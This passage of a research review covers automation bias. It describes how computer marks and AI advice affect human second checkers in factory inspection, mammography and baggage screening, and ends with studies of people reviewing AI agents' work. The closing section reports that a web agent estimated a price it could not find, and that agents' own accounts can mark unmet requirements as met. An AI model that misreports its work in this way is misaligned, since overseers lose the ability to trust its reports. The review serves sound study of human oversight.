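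The engineers designed the system to spare operators' eyes by having them look only at the places the AI had flagged. Operators who followed that design were not slackening, even though looks fell by 82%. The same drop would be strong evidence of lost effort in any of the laboratory experiments, where the instructions told people to search the whole item. However, an operator who looks only at flagged spots can correct the AI's false alarms but has little chance of finding defects it missed.

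The AI was about 85% accurate. The engineers accepted this for the pilot because the operator verifies every flagged spot and most of the errors were false alarms, often on white hoods, where the software mistook lit button icons for defects. They don't report how many defects the AI missed or how many left the factory, before or after the change. They also compared results before and after the change without a control group, so practice or the new lighting may account for some of the difference. The factory could measure how often operators catch defects the software misses by sending through hoods with known defects that it fails to flag and counting how many the operator finds.

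## Cancer and baggage screening with computer marks

Radiologists who read mammograms and officers who watch baggage X-rays do much the same job as the inspectors at Siemens, but their targets are rare and missing one can be fatal. Researchers have tested how computer marks affect such searches since at least the early 1990s. Many of the participants were professionals, so the studies bear on whether trained people also become less thorough when a machine has checked first, a question the circuit-board experiment left open.

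Radiologists call the older programs *computer-aided detection*, or CAD. These programs mark spots that resemble a tumour or a cluster of calcium specks, and the radiologist decides whether to *recall* the woman, meaning call her back for more tests. American clinics widely adopted CAD before anyone had shown that it helped in practice. A 2007 study of more than 222,000 women compared clinics with and without it. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reported that the clinics with CAD raised more false alarms and did not clearly find more cancers. Newer programs learn from large collections of images and are much more accurate, but they also mark spots for a radiologist to judge.

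### How a mark steers a search

A mark draws the reader's eye to one place. This helps if the tumour is there, but if it is somewhere else, the reader may stop looking too soon, as many participants did when the boxes on the chocolate moulds were misplaced. A reader who is used to marks may also assume there is nothing to find in an unmarked image.

Müller and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that the features that make marks most useful also make them most harmful when they are wrong. Two such features are the marks' reliability, as in Moher's experiment with red circles, and their shape. In a 1993 experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, full circles around suspected tumours helped people find targets inside them more than dashed circles or pairs of bars did, but made people worse at finding targets outside them.

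### Mammogram readers and a program that missed most cancers

The best-known experiment with professional readers grew out of a British trial of a CAD program called R2 ImageChecker. Fifty readers had looked at 180 sets of mammograms twice, once with the program's marks and once without, and the marks made no difference on average. But the program had missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) therefore used a new set of 60 cases. Half had cancer, and the program had missed 20 of those 30 cancers, marking only harmless spots in 11 cases and nothing in the other nine.

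Twenty readers from the trial inspected the new set with the program's marks. They recalled only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers who saw marks in the trial. To find out whether the cases were simply harder, the researchers asked 19 other readers to inspect the same set without marks. These are the shares of decisions that were correct:

| Cases | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
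| Cancers the program marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |
| Healthy women (30) | 90% | 86% |

The differences were significant for both kinds of cancer the program had missed, but not for the ones it had marked correctly. The cases were hard. Six experienced readers re-examined the cancers knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six of the 30 were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers with marks found 61% of the cancers and readers without marks found 73%.

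Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with marks also recalled fewer women of every kind, including healthy women and those whose cancers the program had marked correctly, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, regardless of the marks. That cannot easily explain the whole result, because the gap between the groups was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only nine for correctly marked ones.

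The readers' experience with the program may explain why detection suffered most for unmarked cancers. The program put an average of about two marks on each case, so a case without any stood out. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases had between seven and 13 unmarked cases, of which only one or two contained cancer. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases did. The odds that an unmarked case contained cancer had therefore more than doubled, and nobody had told the readers, so any reader who took the absence of marks as reassuring was more likely to miss a cancer. Only ten of the 20 readers filled in the questionnaire afterwards, and four of them thought the program had missed the usual proportion of cancers.

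A reader reassured in this way could have stopped searching early, or could have seen something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the program hadn't marked it. The researchers thought both had probably happened, but they couldn't distinguish the two from recall decisions alone.

### Where readers look

Eye trackers can show whether people search less. In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had 47 people with no medical training search for targets in an image full of noise. For some of them, a simulated program marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless items. In one experiment, people with marks were better at finding targets overall but missed more of the unmarked ones than people without marks. In another, the marks gave information about what an item was, not where to look, and people did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. People with marks looked at a smaller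 share of the image in both experiments, so a narrower search did not always lead to more missed targets.

Studies of professionals have found different effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a study of bowel scans in which computer marks led readers to look at polyps sooner but spend longer on each scan. In 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms with and without a modern AI system (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). With the AI, the radiologists were more accurate and looked longer at the tumours, but their gaze covered less of the rest of the breast. According to *Sharper Screening*, they took about 31 seconds per case with AI and 29 without, so, as with the chocolate moulds, the total time would not have revealed the change in where they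 looked.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found the opposite in a pilot with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, but their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs and they took 4.9 seconds longer. Some of the extra time and coverage may have come from being new to the task, because all three saw the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later.

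The main analysis covered only lesions that the boxes marked correctly, and these cannot show whether a radiologist is still searching. In another 12 images, the supposed AI had missed the lesion and drawn no box. Two radiologists did slightly better on these images in the session with boxes. The third found eight of the 12 lesions in the session without boxes, but only two in the session with them. This radiologist also accepted 99% of the correct boxes and was the fastest, typically taking about five seconds per image while the others took 13 or more. With so few people and images, this could be chance, but it is what one would expect if some readers stop searching and others don't, a difference that an average would hide.

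Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested more readers, with an AI that was wrong about a larger share of the cases. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read them again with a commercial AI that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score. The researchers had chosen cases on which the AI often failed. It missed 14 cancers and wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women.

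For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes also came to rest on the image slightly less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. The lead researchers told Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that readers had missed tumours because they put less effort into searching. But their eyes came to rest only about 6% less often, while their detection rate fell by almost half, so the change in search can hardly explain the whole drop.

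The results for healthy women may help explain the rest. Among those whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and only 21% without it. Readers were less suspicious with the wrong marks, although the marks should have made them more so. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the AI had marked three areas but scored none higher than 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did with it. They may have taken the low scores to mean that the spots were harmless. If so, the AI also led them to dismiss cancers they had seen, which is the second of the two possibilities Alberdi's team raised.

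The readers all worked without AI first, so they could also have become more reluctant to recall women by the second round. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in practice, and unlike the circuit-board robot, it had no run of reliable work beforehand. The readers had little experience with AI of this kind, so they probably already trusted it when the study began.

### Radiologists given wrong ratings

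Several experiments since 2023 have tested how radiologists respond to deliberately wrong ratings. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram was shown with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

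When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for the most experienced. Dratsch and colleagues did not test anyone without AI, so we don't know how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone, and the drop may overstate the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

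A team led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan had six breast radiologists rate 200 mammograms without AI, then with an AI's ratings, and finally with ratings and a heatmap, leaving at least a month between rounds. For 30% of the mammograms, the team secretly shifted the AI's rating by one category, which made it wrong but plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when the radiologists saw the wrong rating before deciding on their own, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases. When they saw it only after giving their own rating, they still changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180. Both figures roughly halved when heatmaps were added, but the radiologists were then seeing the same mammograms for the third time, so practice may have contributed.

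The similarity of the two figures matters for a popular remedy, which is to have people look first and show them the computer's result afterwards. Kunar tested this with volunteers who searched for rare cancers in mammograms. Those who searched before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. Looking first helps people search because they cover the image before any mark can narrow where they look. But the Milan experiment suggests that it does little to protect their judgement, because radiologists who had already reached the right answer gave it up about a third of the time.

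Experience helps, but how much depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the wrongly marked scans normal when they had no AI and only 23% when they saw its marks. Very experienced readers called 63% normal both times, evidently because they could judge the marked vessels for themselves. Veteran readers in the British study still missed many of the cancers the AI had not marked, perhaps because a missing mark gave them nothing to examine.

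### Radiologists as second checkers

In most of these experiments, the AI's advice appears while a person reads the images. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) instead had a second checker read the mammograms after a first, with the first checker's marks visible. The first checker was either an AI or one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists then read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, and could keep, delete or add marks. For each second checker and each woman, a computer randomly chose whether the marks came from the AI or a person, and whether the second checker would know which.

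In 52 of the readings, the first checker had missed a cancer. The second checkers found 20 of these missed cancers (38%) but deleted 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI, so the total found rose only from 316 to 323 of 368. (The same cancer counts several times because several people read each woman's images.) The final detection rate was 90.7% when a radiologist had gone first and 85.2% when the AI had, although the AI alone found about as many cancers as the average radiologist. If the second checkers had kept those 13 marks, the rate after the AI would have been about 92%.

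These second checkers did not trust the AI too much. When the first reading was equally correct, they were about twice as likely to reach the right decision after the AI as after a radiologist, mostly because they rejected the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether a person or an AI had gone first. They had good reason to be sceptical, since the AI had wrongly flagged 28% of healthy breasts and the radiologists 15%, but their scepticism also led them to miss some real cancers. The experiment cannot show whether the four second checkers searched less thoroughly than usual, because they never read a mammogram without a first checker's marks.

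Radiologists in everyday screening also discount AI warnings. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, an AI read every mammogram independently alongside two radiologists, who then decided which women to recall. DOTmed reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. In AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers warn that this behaviour may hide some of the benefit AI could bring.

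### Baggage screeners

Airport security software outlines areas of a bag's X-ray image that may contain explosives, and a screener decides whether to open the bag. Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018) and Huegli and colleagues (2020) studied how these marks affect screening. According to Müller and colleagues' summary of the results, marks helped most where people did poorly without them, either because they had little experience or because the threat was hard to tell from harmless contents. Bare explosives, for example, can look like ordinary organic material. The older mammography research fits this pattern. Alberdi's group returned to the question in 2008 and found that marks had improved the results of weaker readers and worsened those of the strongest.

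Computer marks can also make people miss threats in baggage screening. In a 2005 experiment, Goh and colleagues compared marks that showed where a threat might be with a message saying only that the bag might contain one. The marks helped people find the threats they pointed to but made them worse at finding unmarked ones. People who received only the message kept searching for themselves, but the message helped them little.

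These experiments recorded people's decisions but not where they looked, so they don't show whether screeners who missed an unmarked weapon had stopped searching or had looked at it without recognising it. The difference matters for airports because extra practice with X-ray images might help screeners who fail to recognise weapons but would do little for those who stop searching.

### How a worse search can still find more cancers

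The laboratory studies show that readers often miss more of the cancers that AI misses. As on the circuit boards, the person and the machine can still find more together than the person would alone. Suppose an AI correctly marks 85 of every 100 cancers, and the marks help a reader with those but halve the reader's success with the remaining 15:

| | Marked by the AI | Missed by the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
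| Cancers | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Found by a reader without AI | 64 | 8 | 72 |
| Found by a reader with AI | 76 | 4 | 80 |

Eight more women have their cancer found, even though the reader has become much worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses. Marks lower the total only if the reader misses more additional unmarked cancers than they gain in marked ones. Even if detection of unmarked cancers fell by 32 percentage points, as in the British eye-tracking study, an AI that marks 85% of cancers would still raise the total if it improved the reader's detection of marked cancers by six points.

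The same calculation shows why some laboratory results look so bad. In Alberdi's experiment, the program had marked only ten of the 30 cancers, and readers without the marks found 90% of those ten. Even if the marks had raised that to 100%, each reader would have found only one more of the ten, while finding nearly four fewer of the other 20. The researchers included many cancers the program had missed to study how readers respond to such failures, so the overall result doesn't estimate the marks' effect in a clinic.

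The strongest evidence from clinics is the Swedish MASAI trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the software scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious findings. To find out what the radiologists had missed, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one.

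Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it (p = 0.031). Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier results from the trial, in which AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%.

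The two percentages are hard to compare because they describe different sets of cancers. If 80.5% of cancers were found at screening and the other 19.5% amounted to 1.55 per 1,000 women, then screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000. The same calculation gives 5.0 without AI. Screening with AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones were probably tumours that would not have become apparent within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better guide to what the readers missed, and on that measure screening with AI was at least no worse.

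The trial was large, but it provides little evidence about how carefully any one radiologist looked. It compared two ways of organising screening, which differed in the number of readers, the order of the work and the marks on the screen. It had no group in which one radiologist read alone without AI. A radiologist could have become less attentive without changing the result, because the software's finds would have made up for it. A lighter workload could also have made radiologists more attentive.

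Researchers could help to answer the question by running the software on the stored mammograms of the women screened without AI, then comparing how often radiologists in each group found the cancers that it scores as low risk. If the software scored a tenth of the cancers as low risk, each group would have about 40 of them, enough to reveal only a large difference. It would also be hard to tell whether radiologists missed cancers because they paid less attention or because there was no second reader, since the software sends low-risk mammograms to just one radiologist.

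Sorting the mammograms also changes how common cancer is among those each radiologist reads. Jeremy Wolfe, whose experiments did much to establish the low-prevalence effect, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that if AI removed half the cases from a group in which 0.4% of women have cancer, the rate among the remaining cases would still be only 0.8%. He wondered whether radiologists would behave as if it were much higher. Among the mammograms that the AI rates as low risk, cancer is even rarer than in ordinary screening, and in the Swedish arrangement only one person reads them.

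## Experiments that change only how the machine is described

The circuit-board experiment changed several things at once. A cleaner test of social loafing keeps the work identical and changes only a sentence or two about who did it first. If people put in less effort because they feel part of a team, they should check a draft less carefully when told that an AI "teammate" wrote it than when told that an AI "tool" did. Several researchers have recently tried something like this, but most asked participants for ratings instead of counting the mistakes they caught.

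### A budget from ALEX-3

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers 20 minutes to mark as many planted errors as they could in five documents, and counted how many they found. Finance managers checked budgets, and human-resources managers checked job descriptions. Managers were randomly assigned to read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had drafted them, or that a human employee named Alex had. Alex and ALEX-3 both reported to the manager and appeared on the organisational chart.

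The descriptions differed in more than the name. Managers had only "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers with the tool were also, in a sense, checking their own draft, while the others were checking a subordinate's. Wiles and colleagues intended this last difference because they expected people to be most careful when checking what they regard as their own work.

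After the review, managers could ask for another reviewer. They gained lottery-style tickets for asking if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more. They also divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI and the company's leaders. In the table, the figures for the two employees are the tool group's average plus the estimated effect of the description:

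| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All managers** | | | |
| Errors found | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Asked for another reviewer | 46% | 49% | 45% |
| Accountability assigned to self | 59 | 58 | 56 |
| **Managers whose companies list AI agents on the chart** | | | |
| Errors found | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability assigned to self | 51 | 42 | 57 |

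Across all managers, the description made no difference to the share of errors found. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ALEX-3 runs from about four percentage points fewer to four more. On the circuit boards, the robot's partners found about 19 points fewer of the critical defects than people working alone. The description alone cannot have produced a gap nearly that wide in the managers' task. The test is somewhat weaker than its sample size would imply, because about a quarter of the managers who read about the tool or the human employee could not say afterwards who had drafted the documents.

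Wiles and colleagues emphasise the 23% of surveyed managers who said that their company already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. When these managers believed ALEX-3 had written the documents, they found seven points fewer errors than with the tool, a drop of about 19%. The 16% drop that the researchers highlight is in a combined score, which also counts how many of a manager's marks were correct. The researchers argue that "AI employee" is an empty phrase to most managers but a real category to those whose companies use it.

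That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If the subgroup made up 23% of the final sample, only about 60 managers in it read each description. In the same subgroup, managers found about five points *more* errors with the human employee than with the tool. Nobody had predicted this, and it suggests how much an estimate can vary by chance in so small a group. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance but do not state that they registered this split. In their favour, they also split the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of those splits showed the same pattern.

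The requests for another reviewer can also be read in two ways. Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that managers were "kicking it down the road". But managers with ALEX-3 may have asked for help because they knew they had checked badly. Under the rules, someone who has found 30% of the errors earns tickets by asking for help, and in the subgroup, managers with ALEX-3 made the choice that the rules rewarded about 17 percentage points more often than managers with the tool.

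Social loafing doesn't explain the subgroup's result well, because managers should then have been careless with a human subordinate's work too. Wiles's explanation is that managers feel responsible for mistakes in a tool's output, but blame an AI employee that the company assigned to them. Careless checking would then depend on whether managers see the draft as their own. However, the experiment counted errors without recording how long managers spent on each page, so they may have read everything and missed more, as the robot's partners apparently did. Managers also had no chance to get used to a reliable partner, because the documents were full of errors and the session lasted 20 minutes.

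BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of a magazine article by members of the research team, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, but omits that this drop appeared only in the subgroup. It cites a study of more than 1,200 managers, which is the number who took the survey; 813 took part in the experiment.

### Teammates and tools in other kinds of work

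Nosratabadi (2026) describes two experiments, each with 400 people, in the data record for *The Teammate Trap*. In the first, people screened venture investments with an AI presented as either an analytical tool or a teammate. In the second, people moderated content with an AI described in one of the same two ways, under either high or low accountability. The paper's full title attributes social loafing to the teammate description, but the record doesn't include the size of the effect or how Nosratabadi measured effort.

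The accountability test is the most direct way to distinguish loafing from complacency. The promise of individual feedback restored full checking among human pairs in the chemical plant. If accountability also closes the gap in checking between people told the AI is a teammate and people told it is a tool, loafing becomes the better explanation. Nosratabadi also tested whether the teammate description works by making the AI seem more able to act on its own. If it does, the description changes people's beliefs about the machine as well as their sense of being in a team, and believing a machine is more capable also encourages complacency.

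Neither task is quite inspection. When ventures are screened, nobody knows which will succeed, so the first checker can't miss a defect the way an inspector can miss a crack. Content moderation is closer to inspection, because a post that breaks the rules is a kind of defect that a moderator can overlook.

Counting objects on a screen also has a right answer. *Performance in Human-AI Teams* reports a laboratory experiment in Warsaw in which 214 people did a visual counting task over four rounds, with a human teammate in some and an AI in others. Each person's outcome depended on the teammate in only some rounds. The researchers wanted to know whether a drop in performance they had seen when people competed would also appear when teammates depended on each other, as an inspector and a robot usually do. The task measures performance, but each person does their own counting, so nobody has to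 find what a partner missed.

Two conference papers tested for loafing in groups that included an AI. *Idle Minds* (2025) found that the AI's effect on loafing varied with how present people felt the AI was and how confident they were in their own knowledge. The finding about confidence is consistent with Karau and Williams's account, since people who doubt their own knowledge will not expect their effort to add much. But confidence would also matter without a team, because an inspector who can't tell dust from a crack has good reason to leave the decision to a reliable machine.

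In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) had seven groups of four people brainstorm and evaluate ideas on the chat platform Discord with a chatbot's help. They concluded that AI does not inherently increase loafing. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. With only 28 people, the study is better evidence of how people use a chatbot than of how much their effort drops on average. Brainstorming is also more like the gift-bag task than like inspection, because each extra idea counts no matter what the others have contributed.

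Labelling work as AI-made can lower people's effort even when they are not in a team with a machine. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* summarises research in which Dutch and American participants saw slogans labelled as AI-made. Those who believed the label found the task less meaningful and put in less effort. In the online experiment by Getu and colleagues, by contrast, people made less effort for artificial teammates that seemed human. Brookings warns that even small effects could add up for workers who often see AI output. An inspector might similarly see little point in checking a machine's work, even without trusting it much or thinking of it as a partner.

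### Responsibility without a check

Other experiments ask people whom they hold responsible. People tend to hold themselves more responsible when they work with an AI than with another person, which seems to contradict the idea that people shift blame to the machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 302 people to imagine processing bank loans with either an AI system or a colleague. The participants then read that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminatory lending, and rated their own responsibility from 0 to 100. The average was 47.8 for people paired with the AI and 40.8 for people paired with a colleague, a small difference (d = 0.24, p = 0.036).

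Three more experiments, with about 1,500 people in all, found gaps of 9 to 13 points. The gap appeared whether people judged themselves or another employee, and whether the team had falsified clients' finances or only misnumbered some files. Participants thought the AI had less freedom than a colleague to make its own decisions, and this perception accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments.

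The managers who checked documents also assigned themselves slightly more accountability with the AI tool (59 points) than with the human employee (56 points), but a difference that small could easily be chance. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human colleague, whereas the shift of blame towards ALEX-3 came from comparing two descriptions of an AI.

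Participants in the loan experiments rated their responsibility for an imagined mistake after learning of it, and did not check any loans themselves. A second checker needs to feel responsible earlier, while the defect can still be caught. Even then the feeling may not help, since The Psychologist noted that people who worked with the robot in the circuit-board study also felt responsible.

People's ratings of trust do not always match their behaviour. In three online experiments that a Berlin university ran in 2020 and 2021, people assessed loans, simulated X-rays and chemical containers with identical recommendations, which they were told came from an AI, a conventional computer program or an experienced colleague. They trusted the colleague most and held the colleague more responsible, with hardly any difference between the AI and the ordinary program. On the loans, however, they departed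 from the recommendations equally often regardless of the supposed source.

Half of the participants received one obviously wrong recommendation, such as a full loan for someone with heavy debts and no job. The researchers excluded the 77 people who followed it exactly, about one in six of those who received it, because they couldn't tell whether these people had trusted the adviser too much or hadn't been paying attention. Comparing how many of the 77 had followed the AI, the program and the colleague would be better evidence about checking than any of the trust ratings.

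Researchers have also compared descriptions by asking people about their attitudes to the team or the AI. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI as a teammate or as a tool, then rate the team's cohesion and their trust in the system. *What's in a Name?* (2026) compares how readily people accept an AI labelled "teammate", "support" or "tool". Such results could help a company that wants its staff to adopt a system, but people who are willing to work with a machine aren't necessarily willing to check it.

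### Warnings that the machine makes mistakes

A description can also tell people how often the machine fails. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested such warnings in three experiments with about 600 people. Participants classified tissue images as healthy or diseased by whether there were more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on the first 60 images, and they classified another 25 without it. The AI made only one kind of mistake with each person, calling healthy tissue diseased for some and diseased tissue healthy for others.

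In the first experiment, some people read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some read nothing about its accuracy. Those who read the error rate followed fewer of the wrong suggestions. In earlier experiments with other tasks, Kim and Song had found that stating either the error rate or the accuracy rate lowered reliance, with no difference between the two. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also helped.

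The third experiment included a group that read the warning and then worked without any AI. Most studies of AI advice have no such group. The warning gave some protection to the people with an AI, but they still made more errors than the unassisted group, on a task that was easy to do without help.

Vicente and Matute were mainly interested in what people did after the AI was gone. In an earlier study, they had found that people kept making a biased AI's mistakes without its help. The warnings reduced this carry-over. The carry-over matters for a second check because someone who has learned the machine's blind spots will overlook the same defects even when searching carefully.

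These experiments measured decisions and involved no search. The whole image was on the screen, so participants who accepted a wrong answer could see the evidence against it. The results are therefore mostly about whether people will reject a wrong mark, which the radiologists in Milan failed to do when they gave up correct ratings to match the AI. They provide little evidence on whether a warning would make an inspector go back to the unmarked parts of a board.

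Older experiments suggest that a warning alone won't make people catch a machine's mistakes. Skitka's students and the people who worked with the robot all knew that the machine could be wrong, and they still let many mistakes through.

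## Do the findings apply to people who review AI agents' work?

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. A coding agent, for example, reads a request, edits the program files, runs some tests and reports that the job is done. The person who asked for the work then decides whether to accept it. That person is a kind of second checker, because the agent has usually tested its own work first. But the agent also made the work that the person reviews, and the reviewer has no printed sheet of possible defects.

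### Programmers who accepted faulty code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task. The researchers arranged for two functions to be correct, two to fail visibly and two to contain a silent defect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get each function through automatic tests before handing it over. Functions with a silent defect passed those tests, and the instructions warned that a pass did not guarantee that a function met every requirement.

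In one task, the agent had to calculate a member's balance from charges and refunds. The faulty version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. They were not idle. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. The 43 misses break down like this:

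| What the participant did | Silent defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory tests | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

The circuit-board researchers suspected the robot's partners of looking without noticing. The closest match here is the five cases in which people had the evidence on the screen and did not recognise it. Far more often, in 29 of the 43 misses, participants never tested any particular requirement. Unlike the robot's partners, who knew exactly what a crack looked like, these programmers had to think of what might be wrong before they could look for it.

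In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results after the first three tasks hardly changed their confidence, although the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught.

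Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 on those in which they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading and thinking. Smart glasses recorded their eye movements. Across all participants, the eyes came to rest less often per minute on tasks with caught defects, but among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed one, they came to rest more often on those tasks. The analysis covered how often and how far the eyes moved, so it can't show whether someone looked at the faulty line.

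Overall, a visible failure didn't put participants on their guard. They caught 39% of the silent defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after. Dissanayake and colleagues emphasize a difference in timing. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained six people, and the reported figures don't match, since 40% of 35 is 14 defects but the two groups total 13. If the missing defect belongs to the smaller group, an ordinary exact test no longer finds a significant difference. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

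The biggest gap in the design is that nobody wrote the same functions without an agent or reviewed them as a colleague's work. The 61% of defects that participants failed to fix may therefore be due more to the defects themselves than to working with an agent. Success rates ranged from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest. The rarity of defects can't explain the misses, because two thirds of the functions were faulty when the agent delivered them.

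*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) has a comparison group, but it tests only the effect of a label. Participants reviewed code in which some segments had a header crediting a fictional AI tool, while other participants saw the same segments without the header. People gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent longer on it. Believing that an AI wrote code does not seem to be enough to make programmers careless.

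### A clearer account of the agent's steps

Agents that browse the web leave long logs of their actions that few people want to read. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make these logs easier to check. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser.

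In the first study, participants worked with the agent on several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

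The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was used for different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' reasons for accepting wrong answers are perhaps more useful. Many wrote that the agent had approached the task reasonably, but a reasonable approach can still include a badly executed step.

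For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark that this was unknown, and a red cross that the result contradicted it. They wrote the checklists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green mark. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They saw four with the ordinary log and four with the new display:

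| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds per answer | 233 | 221 |
| Seconds when they correctly spotted an error | 271 | 230 |
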